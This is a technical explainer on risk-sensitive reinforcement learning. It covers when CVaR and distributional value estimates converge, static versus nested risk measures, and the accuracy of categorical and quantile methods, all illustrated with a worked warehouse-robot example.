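# When risk-sensitive value estimates fail to converge, and what that means for safety

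## Value estimates, tail risk and convergence

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act in an environment from the numerical rewards it receives. Most methods train the agent to collect as much reward as possible on average. In risk-sensitive methods, the agent estimates how bad its outcomes could get and chooses actions by that estimate, giving up some average reward for protection against rare disasters. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) lists uses that researchers have proposed for such methods, including automated driving, robot collision avoidance, HIV treatment and the timing of liver transplants.

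The agent usually computes the estimate by starting from a guess and repeatedly updating it from the rewards and its other guesses. For average reward, a classical proof shows that this procedure converges to the correct answer from any starting guess. For the risk of bad outcomes, the proof carries over to some procedures but not others. The difference is easy to miss, and Hau and colleagues found that several published proofs of optimality for one popular method were wrong. The average-reward case comes first because every later result either reuses its proof or involves a case where one of the proof's steps fails.

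### States, policies and returns

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent's environment. It consists of states, actions available in each state, rewards, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action.

As an example, consider a warehouse robot with two states, the shelf and the dock. At the shelf, it picks up a parcel and takes one of two routes to the dock. The corridor always gives a reward of 1. The ramp is quicker and gives a reward of 2, but on one crossing in twenty the robot tips over and receives −12 instead. Someone then rights it, and it continues to the dock. At the dock, the robot hands over the parcel, receives a reward of 4 and returns to the shelf.

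A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always take the corridor". The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with each step's reward multiplied by one more factor of the discount γ than the last. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.5, the corridor policy's return from the shelf is 1 + 0.5·4 + 0.25·1 + 0.125·4 + … = 4, and its return from the dock is 6. The ramp policy's return is random because nobody knows which crossings will end badly, but it averages 4.4 from the shelf and 6.2 from the dock. A state's value under a policy is the average return from that state. The ramp policy gives both states a higher value, so a robot that maximizes only average return should take the ramp.

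### Why repeated updates reach one answer

Summing an infinite series is seldom practical, so most algorithms use a recursion instead. The value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The Bellman operator, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, turns this equation into an update. It takes any guess V at the values and returns a new guess TV:

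(TV)(x) = E[r + γV(x′)],

where x is the current state, r the reward and x′ the next state. Each new number rests partly on another guess and not on a completed run of rewards, a practice that the field calls bootstrapping. A guess that the update leaves unchanged is a fixed point, and the true values are one.

For the corridor policy, each update sets the new shelf value to 1 + 0.5 × (old dock value) and the new dock value to 4 + 0.5 × (old shelf value). The table shows the results from two very different pairs of starting values, with the shelf's value first in each pair.

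| Round | Start at (0, 0) | Start at (20, −10) | Largest gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (20, −10) | 20 |
| 1 | (1, 4) | (−4, 14) | 10 |
| 2 | (3, 4.5) | (8, 2) | 5 |
| 3 | (3.25, 5.5) | (2, 8) | 2.5 |
| 4 | (3.75, 5.625) | (5, 5) | 1.25 |

Individual estimates overshoot and oscillate, but the largest gap halves every round, and both columns approach (4, 6). The update uses the same rewards for any two guesses U and V, so the rewards cancel when one subtracts TV from TU, leaving γ times an average of the differences between U and V. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so after each update the largest difference is at most γ times its previous size. Mathematicians call the largest difference over all states the sup-norm distance, and an update that shrinks it this way a γ-contraction.

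Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that repeating the update converges to it from any starting point. If the first update moves the guess by a distance d, the second moves it by at most γd, the third by at most γ²d, and so on. These steps add up to a finite total, so the guesses converge to a limit, which the update leaves unchanged. There cannot be two fixed points, because the update would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged. The proof also shows that after n rounds the estimate lies within γⁿd/(1 − γ) of the answer. From (0, 0) the first update moves the dock's estimate by 4, so the error after four rounds is at most 0.5, and the actual error is 0.375. Convergence is slow when the discount is close to 1. Seven rounds are guaranteed to cut the largest error at least a hundredfold at γ = 0.5, but the same guarantee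 takes 459 rounds at γ = 0.99.

The theorem requires that distances between guesses be finite and that the space of guesses be complete, meaning that any sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. Both conditions hold for finite lists of numbers, but they need checking when the guesses are functions of a continuous variable or probability distributions.

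So far the calculation has only evaluated a fixed policy. An agent that wants to improve its policy can update each state's estimate using the action that current estimates rank highest. This is the greedy, or optimality, form of the Bellman operator. In the example, it replaces the shelf's reward of 1 with the ramp's higher average of 1.3, and the estimates converge to 4.4 and 6.2. For means, the convergence proof still holds, because the maxima of two lists never differ by more than the largest difference between corresponding entries. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, note that both forms of the operator are contractions and that applying either one repeatedly converges exponentially fast. An agent that does not know the probabilities can replace the expectation with samples from experience, as standard algorithms such as Q-learning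 do.

### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, at level α is the average of the worst α share of returns. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and smaller levels are more cautious. The measure comes from finance, where it is also called expected shortfall or average value-at-risk. Finance writers usually apply it to losses at a confidence level such as 0.95. For returns, where higher is better, that corresponds to the lower tail at α = 0.05.

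Consider a single ramp crossing as a complete episode. The return is −12 with probability 0.05 and 2 otherwise. At α = 0.1 the worst tenth of outcomes contains all of the accidents, which fill half of it, and an equal mass of ordinary crossings. The average is

(0.05 × (−12) + 0.05 × 2) / 0.1 = −5.

The corridor's return never varies, so its CVaR is 1 at every level. A robot that maximises CVaR at this level takes the corridor, even though the ramp has a higher average return.

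The calculation had to split the probability at 2, counting 0.05 of it in the tail and leaving out the other 0.90. Many papers define CVaR as the average of the returns at or below a cut-off. That is correct for continuous distributions, but here it would include every return and give 1.3, while averaging only the returns strictly below the cut-off would give −12. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, settled the definition for distributions with lumps of probability at single values. They showed that the correct value can lie strictly between the results of these two shortcuts, and that only the version that splits the lump is coherent, meaning that it meets a set of consistency requirements for risk measures, one of which is rewarding diversification. This matters for learning algorithms because a finite sample of returns always has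 lumps.

The cut-off is called the value-at-risk, or VaR. It is the α-quantile of the return, which is the smallest number s such that a return of s or less has probability at least α. The ramp's VaR is 2. If an accident gave a return of −1,200 instead of −12, the VaR would still be 2, but the CVaR would drop from −5 to −599.

A second way of writing CVaR does most of the work in the theory. For a random return Z,

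CVaR_α(Z) = max over s of { s − E[(s − Z)₊]/α },

where (s − Z)₊ is the amount by which the return falls short of s, or zero if it does not. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, introduced the formula for losses with continuous distributions, and their later paper extended it to the general case. For the ramp at α = 0.1, take any s between −12 and 2. Only the accidents fall short, the expected shortfall below s is 0.05(s + 12), and the expression in braces equals 0.5s − 6. It rises until s reaches 2, where it is −5. Beyond 2 the ordinary crossings fall short as well, and the expression becomes 13 − 9s, which falls steeply. The maximum is −5, as before, and it sits at the VaR. What the formula buys is that, once s is fixed, the hard part is an ordinary expectation, and expectations are what Bellman operators handle.

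### One tail for the episode, or one at every step

CVaR can be applied to a multi-step episode in two natural ways. Static CVaR applies it once, to the return of the whole episode. Nested CVaR, also called dynamic or iterated CVaR, applies it at every step, to the immediate reward plus the discounted nested CVaR of the next state. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruszczyński, 2009) developed the general theory of such step-by-step measures, including a version of the Bellman update for them.

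The static and nested calculations would agree for the mean, since the average of the conditional averages is the overall average. CVaR lacks this property. Suppose a robot loses a parcel only if its brake fails and then its latch fails too, each with probability 0.2, and that it receives 1 for a parcel delivered and 0 for one lost. Losses happen in 4% of episodes. Static CVaR at α = 0.1 averages the worst 10% of episodes, made up of the 4% that are losses and another 6% that are successes, and gives 0.6. The nested calculation works backwards, taking the worst tenth at each step. Once the brake has failed, the worst tenth of outcomes consists entirely of losses, so that state has value 0. The robot reaches that state with probability 0.2, which is enough to fill the worst tenth at the start, so the nested CVaR is 0.

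Lim and Malik, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022), construct an example of this kind and another in which nested CVaR is too optimistic, so it is not a safe lower bound on static CVaR. Muni, Taboga and colleagues, in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), prefer the static measure because it directly describes the tail of the total return, which is how people tend to understand risk in practice. However, static CVaR does not, in general, have a Bellman recursion on the original states.

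### A plan that looks wrong halfway

Static CVaR is also time-inconsistent. An agent may choose the best plan at the start and then, partway through, prefer a different one under the same measure. Suppose the robot loads a fragile item and breaks it with probability 0.05, for a penalty of 20. It then crosses once, by corridor or ramp, and the episode ends. There is no discounting, and α is again 0.1.

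The best plan is to take the corridor if the item is intact and the ramp if it is broken. Episodes with a breakage then make up half of the worst tenth. Their average return is −20 plus the ramp's mean of 1.3, or −18.7. The other half are intact episodes with a return of 1, so the CVaR is the average of −18.7 and 1, or −8.85. Taking the corridor in both cases gives a CVaR of −9, and taking the ramp in both cases gives −15.

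Suppose the item breaks and the robot recomputes the CVaR of what remains. The ramp scores −5 and the corridor 1, so the robot abandons its plan and takes the corridor. An agent that replans this way ends up with −9 over the whole episode and loses the advantage of the better plan. The arithmetic is correct, but the two calculations use different tails. When the robot calculates from the start, every episode with a breakage lies in the tail, where only the average counts. When it recalculates after the breakage, it takes a new tail inside the old one.

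The robot faces the same routes with the same probabilities whether or not the item broke, so the best plan depends on history as well as the current state. Godbout and Durand, in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), name time inconsistency and history-dependent policies as the two difficulties that led researchers to enlarge the state. Lim and Malik regard this dependence as entirely expected and describe the opposite case, in which an agent that has already collected a large reward can take more risk because even a bad result will leave its total outside the tail. In both cases, the current state omits the reward collected so far. Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average‐Value‐at‐Risk criteria* (2011), showed that adding a running total to the state turns the static problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process.

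### How the estimates fail

An estimate of tail risk can go wrong in three distinct ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

Value estimates can fail to converge when an agent learns whole distributions of returns while improving its policy greedily. If the penalty for tipping the robot over rises from 12 to 18, the ramp's average reward becomes exactly 1, the same as the corridor's. The means still converge to 4 and 6, whichever route the robot takes. But the distributions may not converge, because one route gives a certain return and the other a gamble. If the tie-break depends on the current estimates, the choice of route can flip from round to round, and so can the estimated distribution. A CVaR calculated from that distribution would flip too, even though the mean converged normally. Bellemare and colleagues found this instability only in greedy improvement; for a fixed policy,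 the update of distributions is a contraction.

*They settle in different places from different starts.* Bäuerle and Ott's update on the enlarged state is an example, as Muni and colleagues point out. The infinite-horizon version contains no reward term. It moves the running total forward, looks up the old estimate there and multiplies by γ. Any guess that stays within fixed bounds therefore shrinks towards zero, and the procedure converges smoothly to an estimate of zero everywhere, which carries no information about risk. A guess from a restricted class of unbounded functions converges to the correct answer. Banach's theorem survives, because the correct function is unbounded and lies at an infinite distance from the zero function, and shrinking an infinite distance by γ leaves it infinite. A programmer who initialises a table with zeros, the usual habit, gets the useless answer. (Muni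 and colleagues' own version of the update avoids the problem.)

*They settle on a number that is not the risk of the policy being run.* The procedure can be stable, so watching the estimates level off gives no warning. This can happen when a nested CVaR is read as a static one. In the brake-and-latch example, the update would report 0 for a policy whose static CVaR is 0.6. A more troubling case is the recursion that Hau and colleagues examined, which splits the risk level among the next states. They proved that it evaluates a fixed policy correctly. But when it also chooses actions greedily, it can return a value strictly higher than the CVaR of any policy, however finely the risk levels are divided, which makes the agent appear safer than it can be. The CVaR-greedy operator, which picks actions by the CVaR of the learned distributions, is prone to a different and milder fault, in which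 the estimate is accurate but the policy is poorly chosen.

Proofs in this literature often end by showing that some operator is not a contraction. Banach's fixed-point theorem then can't guarantee convergence, but the update may still converge. For example, the update that replaces a pair of numbers (a, b) with (2b, 0) is not a contraction in the sup-norm, because it takes (0, 1) to (2, 0), doubling the largest error. Yet it reaches (0, 0) from every start within two rounds and stays there. Proving that an update fails to converge requires a cycle or some other sequence of estimates that never settles.

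Some real algorithms also fall in this middle ground. According to *One-step distributional reinforcement learning*, Rowland and colleagues proved in 2018 that a widely used distributional method converges under greedy improvement if the optimal policy is unique. This assumption rules out ties like the one between ramp and corridor. Lim and Malik proposed their own update for static CVaR and proved that, under certain conditions, the return distribution of the best policy is a fixed point. They did not establish whether the update reaches that fixed point from every starting point, but it converged on simple problems with known solutions.

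## Estimating the return distribution of a fixed policy

An agent that wants the CVaR of its policy can estimate the whole distribution of returns from each state and calculate the CVaR from that. The recursion for values carries over once the expectation is taken out. If Z(x) is the random return from state x, then Z(x) has the same distribution as

R + γZ(X′),

where R is the random reward and X′ the random next state. The return-distribution operator turns this equation into an update. It starts from a guess at the distribution for every state. For each possible reward and next state, it shrinks the next state's distribution by γ and shifts it by the reward, then mixes the results according to their probabilities.

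For the warehouse robot that always uses the ramp, with γ = 0.5, we start by guessing that every return is 0. After one round, the return from the shelf is −12 with probability 0.05 and 2 otherwise, and the return from the dock is always 4. After three rounds, the possible returns from the shelf are −13, −9.5, 1 and 4.5. The 5% CVaR from the shelf is −12, −10, −9.68 and −9.18 over the first four rounds, and it approaches the true value of −8.9. The worst 5% of runs are those in which the robot tips over on its first crossing, and their average return is −12 + 0.5 × 6.2 = −8.9, where 6.2 is the average return from the dock.

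### Why the distributions converge

A contraction proof requires a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distances compare two random returns through a coupling, which is a way of sampling them in pairs. Each return must keep its own distribution, but the two may depend on each other in any way. The 1-Wasserstein distance, W₁, is the smallest average gap that any coupling achieves, and the ∞-Wasserstein distance, W∞, is the smallest maximum gap. Because returns are single numbers, the best coupling matches quantiles, pairing the worst outcome of one with the worst of the other, the median with the median, and so on. W₁ is therefore the average gap between the two sets of quantiles, and W∞ is the largest.

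Let U and V be two guesses, each with one distribution per state, and suppose we update both. To compare the results at a state x, we give both updates the same reward and next state x′, and draw the two returns from x′ using the best coupling of their distributions. The rewards cancel, so the gap between the updated returns is γ times the gap between the returns from x′. The average gap is therefore at most γ times the largest W₁ distance over all states. The W₁ distance at x is no larger than this average, because it is a minimum over couplings. The same argument works for W∞ and for the distances in between. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* uses it to prove that the operator for a fixed policy is a γ-contraction in the largest Wasserstein distance over states. By Banach's theorem, the operator then has a single fixed point, the true return distributions.

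The operator does not contract in some other distances, such as total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Munos (2019) uses an example in which each reward is 0 or 1 on a fair coin toss and γ = 0.5. The rewards are then the binary digits of the return, which is uniform between 0 and 2. Starting from a guess of 0, the estimate after n rounds consists of 2ⁿ equally likely values. A uniform distribution gives any finite set of values probability zero, so the total variation distance stays at its maximum of 1. The W₁ distance is 2⁻ⁿ, which is less than a thousandth after ten rounds.

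The estimates are the same in both calculations, and for CVaR they converge. Total variation treats two distinct outcomes as entirely different however close they are, so moving them closer together does not reduce the distance. The Kolmogorov distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution functions, fails for a similar reason. If the reward is fixed and the two guesses are certain returns of 0 and 1, the distance between them stays at 1 after every round. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard training loss for probabilities, does not contract either.

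### From distributions to tail risk

Suppose two distributions lie at W₁ distance w, so that the gap between their quantiles averages w over all levels. In the worst case the whole of that gap sits in the quantiles below α, and CVaR averages it over α instead of over 1. Therefore

|CVaR_α(U) − CVaR_α(V)| ≤ w/α.

*A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (Prashanth and Bhat, 2019) reaches the same bound using the maximum formula for CVaR. For a fixed s, moving a return by some amount changes its shortfall below s by at most that amount, so the two expected shortfalls differ by at most w.

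For w = 1 and α = 0.05, the CVaR estimate can be off by as much as 20, while the mean can be off by at most 1. Lowering the worst 5% of any distribution's outcomes by 20 each reaches this limit, because the outcomes move by 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average and the CVaR falls by 20. *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (2023) also derives w/α as the exact largest change, so no tighter bound holds in general.

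A bound in W∞ applies to CVaR without the factor 1/α, because if no quantile is off by more than w, no average of quantiles is either. With bounded rewards and exact updates, the error in CVaR after n rounds is at most γⁿ times the starting W∞ distance, at every level α. A small α therefore does not slow the exact procedure, but the factor 1/α returns when an approximation controls the error only on average. Every practical method has to approximate. In the coin-toss example, an exact estimate would need more than a billion values after thirty rounds.

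### Fixed atoms

The categorical representation fixes a grid of possible returns, called atoms, and learns a probability for each. An update moves the atoms off the grid, so a projection puts their probability back on it. If a value lands between two atoms, the projection splits its probability between them, giving more to the nearer one. On a grid of whole numbers, a return of 2.3 becomes 2 with probability 0.7 and 3 with probability 0.3, which keeps the mean the same. If a value lands beyond either end of the grid, its probability goes to the atom at that end.

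Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, found that this projection breaks the contraction in the Wasserstein distance Wₚ for every p > 1. Suppose the atoms are whole numbers, and compare a certain return of 0 with a certain return of 0.01. Projection leaves the first unchanged but puts 1% of the second's probability on 1 and the rest on 0. This increases W∞ from 0.01 to 1, far more than a factor of γ can offset.

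Convergence has been proved in the Cramér distance, which is the square root of the area under (F − G)², where F and G are the two cumulative distribution functions. Discounting squeezes the curves horizontally by a factor of γ, which multiplies the area by γ and the distance by √γ. Shifting both distributions by a reward does not change the distance. *A Spectral Revisit of the Distributional Bellman Operator under the Cramér Metric* (2026) makes this decomposition into scaling and shifting explicit. Mixing does not increase the distance, and neither does the projection, because it is orthogonal under this metric. Projection and update together therefore form a √γ-contraction with a single fixed point. The factor √γ is weaker than γ, but the difference is mostly a matter of units, since the Cramér distance between two deterministic returns grows with the square root of the gap between them.

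The sample-based version, categorical temporal-difference learning, observes one transition, projects the resulting target onto the grid, and mixes a little of it into the current estimate. Mixing and projecting are both linear in the probabilities, so the sampled targets equal the exact projected update on average. Rowland and colleagues used this to prove convergence with probability 1 under standard conditions on the step sizes. The proof does not cover C51, the game-playing algorithm that introduced the representation, because C51 replaces the mixing step with a gradient step on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

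The fixed point differs from the true distribution. If the grid covers all returns, the squared Cramér error is at most Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the grid spacing. For CVaR, a bound in W₁ is more useful, and the projected update is also a contraction in that distance. Each projection moves a distribution by at most Δ/2 in W₁, and the errors from successive updates add up to at most Δ/(2(1 − γ)).

Projecting returns onto a coarse grid can make a certain return look random. The corridor policy's return is always 4 from the shelf and 6 from the dock. On a grid of 0, 4 and 8, the estimated distribution for the dock converges to probability 1/2 on each of 4 and 8, and the one for the shelf converges to probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8 on 0, 4 and 8. Both means are correct, but the estimated 10% CVaR from the shelf is 0 instead of 4.

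If the grid covers every return that the range of rewards allows, this error can make the converged CVaR estimate too cautious but never too optimistic. Splitting a value between neighbouring grid points keeps the mean and spreads the outcomes, which can lower a CVaR but never raise it. The later scaling, shifting and mixing preserve that ordering.

A grid that stops short of the worst returns, by contrast, underestimates the risk. Rowland and colleagues account for this by adding 2q²δ to the spacing in their Cramér distance bound, where q is the probability of returns outside the grid and δ is how far outside they can lie. If 1% of returns lie 100 below the lowest atom, the extra term is only 0.02, but moving those returns up to the lowest atom raises the 5% CVaR by 0.01 × 100/0.05 = 20. Because the Cramér distance squares probabilities, rare disasters add little to it, so a small bound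 in that distance is weak evidence that the estimated tail is accurate.

### Learned quantiles

The quantile representation instead gives each of m values a fixed probability of 1/m, and the algorithm learns the values, so nobody has to guess the range of returns in advance. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) showed in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* that the closest such distribution in W₁ to a given return distribution places its values at that distribution's quantiles of levels 1/(2m), 3/(2m), 5/(2m) and so on, the midpoints of m equal slices of probability. The projection therefore keeps only these m quantiles.

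This projection can increase W₁. A coin that pays 1 with probability 0.49 and another that pays 1 with probability 0.51 are only 0.02 apart in W₁, but with m = 1 the projection keeps only their medians, 0 and 1, which are 1 apart. The projection cannot increase W∞, because W∞ is the largest gap between matching quantiles and the projection only selects some of those quantiles. Dabney and colleagues concluded that the update followed by the projection is a γ-contraction in W∞, with one fixed point.

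The rule for learning from samples, quantile temporal-difference learning, is very simple. After a transition with reward r to state x′, it compares each estimate θᵢ with the m targets r + γθⱼ(x′) and changes it by

β × (τᵢ − share of targets below θᵢ),

where β is a small step size and τᵢ is the level of the quantile. If too few targets lie below the estimate, it moves up, and if too many do, it moves down.

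Ordinary temporal-difference learning for means moves an estimate, on average, a fixed fraction of the way to its Bellman target. Each update is therefore a noisy partial step of a contraction, and the standard convergence proofs depend on that. The quantile rule uses only the sign of each error, so an estimate that is off by 1,000 may move as far as one that is off by 1. Its average update is therefore not a partial step of the contraction.

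Under the sample rule, the average movement can also be zero at more than one estimate. In a single ramp crossing with m = 10, the lowest quantile has level 0.05, exactly the probability of an accident. If the estimate is anywhere between −12 and 2, an ordinary crossing raises it by 0.05β 95% of the time, and an accident lowers it by 0.95β 5% of the time. The average movement is therefore zero, and every number in that range is a valid 5% quantile. The exact update avoids this ambiguity by adopting a convention, such as always taking the smallest valid quantile, and each convention gives its own unique fixed point, but the sample rule has no such convention. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation of a two-state problem in which the estimates reached such a region and then wandered around inside it.

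They nevertheless proved that the rule converges to the set of these fixed points with probability 1. The key step recovers the contraction from the signs. When rewards have smooth, strictly increasing distribution functions, the argument follows the estimate farthest from its fixed point, at a distance D. The exact update would place this estimate within γD of the fixed point, so the exact target lies on the same side of the current estimate as the fixed point. The average step, whatever its length, goes towards the target and therefore towards the fixed point, and the largest error shrinks. When individual reward values can have positive probability, the average direction can jump as an estimate changes slightly. The proof then allows any direction between the two sides of the jump, using a differential inclusion, which generalises a differential equation.

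The theorem's assumptions are weak. Rewards need a finite mean but not a finite variance, because no single observation can move an estimate by more than β. The step sizes must add up to infinity and shrink faster than 1/log k, where k counts the updates. But the theorem guarantees only convergence to a set, which is weaker than convergence to a single number. In the ramp example with ten quantiles, it allows a reported 5% CVaR anywhere from −12 to 2.

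### How many quantiles a 5% tail needs

Rowland and colleagues bound the W₁ distance between any of these fixed points and the true return distributions by

(V_max − V_min) / (2m(1 − γ)),

where V_max and V_min are the largest and smallest returns that the range of rewards allows. It has the same form as the W₁ bound for fixed atoms, with the range divided by m in place of the grid spacing. Dividing by α gives a bound for CVaR. To guarantee a 5% CVaR to within a tenth of the range, the formula requires 1,000 quantiles at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. With 20 quantiles at γ = 0.9 it allows an error five times as large as the range itself, which is no guarantee at all.

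These are worst cases, and the actual error may be much smaller. If all randomness ends after k steps, the bound is multiplied by 1 − γᵏ. The quantile representation is exact for the corridor policy, which has no randomness, whereas the coarse grid of atoms represented that policy's certain return as random. The table shows the problem with a small m. It gives the 5% CVaR of a single crossing, computed from the projection, for the ordinary ramp and for one on which a fifth of the accidents result in a loss of 1,200 instead of 12.

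| Number of quantiles | Lowest level kept | Ordinary ramp | Ramp with rare severe accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 5% | anything from −12 to 2 | anything from −12 to 2 |
| 20 | 2.5% | −12 | −12 |
| 100 | 0.5% | −12 | −249.6 |
| True value | | −12 | −249.6 |

An estimate with five quantiles leaves out the accidents. With twenty, a single number, the tail's median, represents the entire 5% tail, and it is unaffected by how bad the worst fifth of accidents are. A CVaR computed this way is really a value-at-risk. In the lecture slides *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare (2023) lists "ignores distribution tails" among the properties of the quantile representation.

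Bootstrapping can worsen an error by passing it from state to state. In another example from Rowland and colleagues, one state gives a reward of 2 and the other −1, with γ = 0.9. With two quantiles, the upper estimate in the first state bootstraps from itself, as if the agent would stay there forever, and converges to 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. The estimated distribution for that state then assigns half its probability to a return that has probability zero, and the other estimates rise because they bootstrap from the value of 20. With 100 quantiles, one estimate is still 20, but it has little effect on the rest.

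The W∞ error of the fixed point need not shrink as m grows, but *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Peng and Zhang, 2026) proved that it does when the rewards meet smoothness conditions. An error in W∞ carries over to CVaR without the factor 1/α. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the first convergence rate for the sample-based rule. With well-chosen step sizes, the W∞ distance to the fixed point after T updates is of order √(m/T), up to logarithmic factors. Estimates of extreme quantiles move towards their targets more slowly, but their updates are also less noisy, and the two effects largely offset each other. With a constant step size, the estimates keep fluctuating at a scale of about the square root of the step size. Both results exclude rewards that take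 single values with positive probability, like the ramp's.

More quantiles thus reduce the representation error but can require more data. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2023) showed that the number of samples sufficient for a W₁ error of ε grows as 1/ε². Without smoothness, guaranteeing the same accuracy for a 5% CVaR through the w/α bound requires an ε twenty times smaller, which raises that number 400-fold.

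Tail estimates converge when the policy is fixed and a table stores a separate entry for each state. Methods with fixed atoms converge to a single answer, while methods with learned quantiles converge to a bounded set. More data brings the estimates closer to the method's fixed points, but only a finer representation brings those fixed points closer to the true return distribution. These guarantees no longer hold if states share parameters, as in a neural network, or if the agent changes its policy by acting greedily on its learned estimates.

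## Applying a risk measure at every step

One way to keep the convergence guarantee while the agent improves its policy is to store a single risk-adjusted number for each state and build the caution into the update. In place of the expectation, the Bellman operator then scores each action with a one-step risk measure ρ, a rule that turns a random amount into one number:

(TV)(x) = max over a of ρ(R + γV(X′)).

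Here R and X′ are the random reward and next state that follow action a. If ρ is CVaR, repeating this update computes nested CVaR.

### Two properties that guarantee convergence

The convergence proof needs only two properties of ρ. First, ρ must be monotone, meaning that if one random amount is at least as large as another in every outcome, its score is at least as high. Second, adding a fixed amount c to every outcome must add exactly c to the score.

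Suppose two guesses U and V differ by at most d at any state. Then in every outcome

R + γU(X′) ≤ R + γV(X′) + γd.

By monotonicity, the score of the left side is at most the score of the right side. By the second property, the sure amount γd comes out of the score, which leaves

ρ(R + γU(X′)) ≤ ρ(R + γV(X′)) + γd.

Swapping U and V gives the same bound in the other direction, so the two scores of any action differ by at most γd. As with means, taking the maximum over actions cannot increase this difference. The update is therefore a γ-contraction in the largest error over states, with or without the maximum, so it has exactly one fixed point by Banach's theorem.

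The result goes back to Ruszczyński's work on risk-averse dynamic programming, whose journal version appeared in 2010. *Semismooth Newton Methods* (2025) notes that his risk-averse versions of the standard algorithms converge much as the originals do. Ruszczyński used coherent measures, which also reward diversification and scale with the stakes. The proof above uses neither property, and *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* lists later authors who relaxed them.

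Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, list CVaR, VaR and the entropic risk measure among those that have both required properties. The entropic measure is

ρ_θ(Z) = −(1/θ) ln E[e^(−θZ)],

where θ > 0 sets the risk aversion. The exponential gives bad outcomes extra weight, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of reward. For small θ the score is roughly the mean minus θ/2 times the variance.

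The table shows these measures applied to the warehouse robot with γ = 0.5. A crossing always ends at the dock, so the update for the ramp adds the score of one crossing to half the dock's value. The corridor scores 1 under every measure.

| One-step measure | Score of one ramp crossing | Shelf value if the robot always takes the ramp | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.3 | 4.4 | ramp |
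| VaR, α = 0.1 | 2 | 5.33 | ramp |
| Entropic, θ = 0.1 | 0.58 | 3.44 | corridor |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | −5 | −4 | corridor |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | −12 | −13.33 | corridor |

Nested VaR converges as reliably as the others, but at α = 0.1 an agent using it would choose the ramp no matter how bad an accident would be. The proof guarantees a unique answer but doesn't show that the measure is sensible.

### When an assumption fails

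Mean minus variance is another way to penalise risk. It leaves sure amounts unchanged, but it isn't monotone, so it can score one option below another that never pays more. For example, a coin toss that pays 4 or 0 has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so it scores −2 and the agent prefers a certain 0.

Estimates based on such a measure can cycle. Suppose a state gives a reward of 20, after which the episode either ends or returns to the same state, with equal probability, and γ = 0.5. If the current estimate is V, the discounted future is worth V/2 or 0, with mean V/4 and variance V²/16. The update is therefore

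V → 20 + V/4 − V²/16.

Starting from 0, the estimate moves to 20, then back to 0, and alternates forever. The update has two fixed points, at about 12.9 and −24.9, but nearby estimates move away from both. Estimates near 0 or 20 settle into the cycle, so small rounding errors would not end the oscillation.

*Risk-Averse Control of Markov Systems with Value Function Learning* (Ruszczyński and Yang, 2023) gives a monotone alternative, mean-semideviation, which penalises only deviations on the bad side of the mean, with a weight of at most 1. At weight 1, the coin toss scores 2 − 1 = 1, above the certain 0.

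Discounting matters too, because without it the proof shows only that the update never moves two guesses further apart. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for each attempt to open a door, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8. It needs 1.25 attempts on average, and the static CVaR of its return at α = 0.1 is −2.5. The nested calculation applies CVaR to each attempt separately, and the worst tenth of outcomes for each attempt are all failures. The update is therefore V → V − 1, so the estimate falls by 1 every round without limit. *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* develops the undiscounted theory for a restricted class of "risk-transient" models, in which the accumulated risk stays finite.

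If rewards are unbounded, the largest error over states may be infinite from the start. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) handles this by dividing the error at each state by a function b that grows with how large values can be there. If one step can increase the risk-adjusted size of b by at most a factor c, and c times the discount is below 1, the update is a contraction when errors are measured this way.

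### The price of nesting

Nesting removes the time inconsistency of static CVaR, which made the robot with the broken item abandon its plan. The policy that maximises a nested measure depends only on the current state, and no policy that uses the full history does better. Ruszczyński and Yang also recall a converse, that a risk measure for sequences of rewards must be a nest of one-step measures if it is monotone, passes sure amounts through unchanged, scores a sequence of zeros as zero and never reverses its rankings over time.

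Benyamine and colleagues proved a related restriction for agents that are unsure of the transition probabilities and apply a risk measure once to that uncertainty. Under mild conditions, a Bellman recursion exists only if the measure is the average, the worst case or the best case. They suggest avoiding this restriction by nesting the risk measure or enlarging the state.

However, a nested value can be far from the risk of the whole episode. For the robot that always takes the ramp, the static 5% CVaR from the shelf is −8.9, while the nested value is −13.33, the return the robot would get if it tipped over on every crossing forever.

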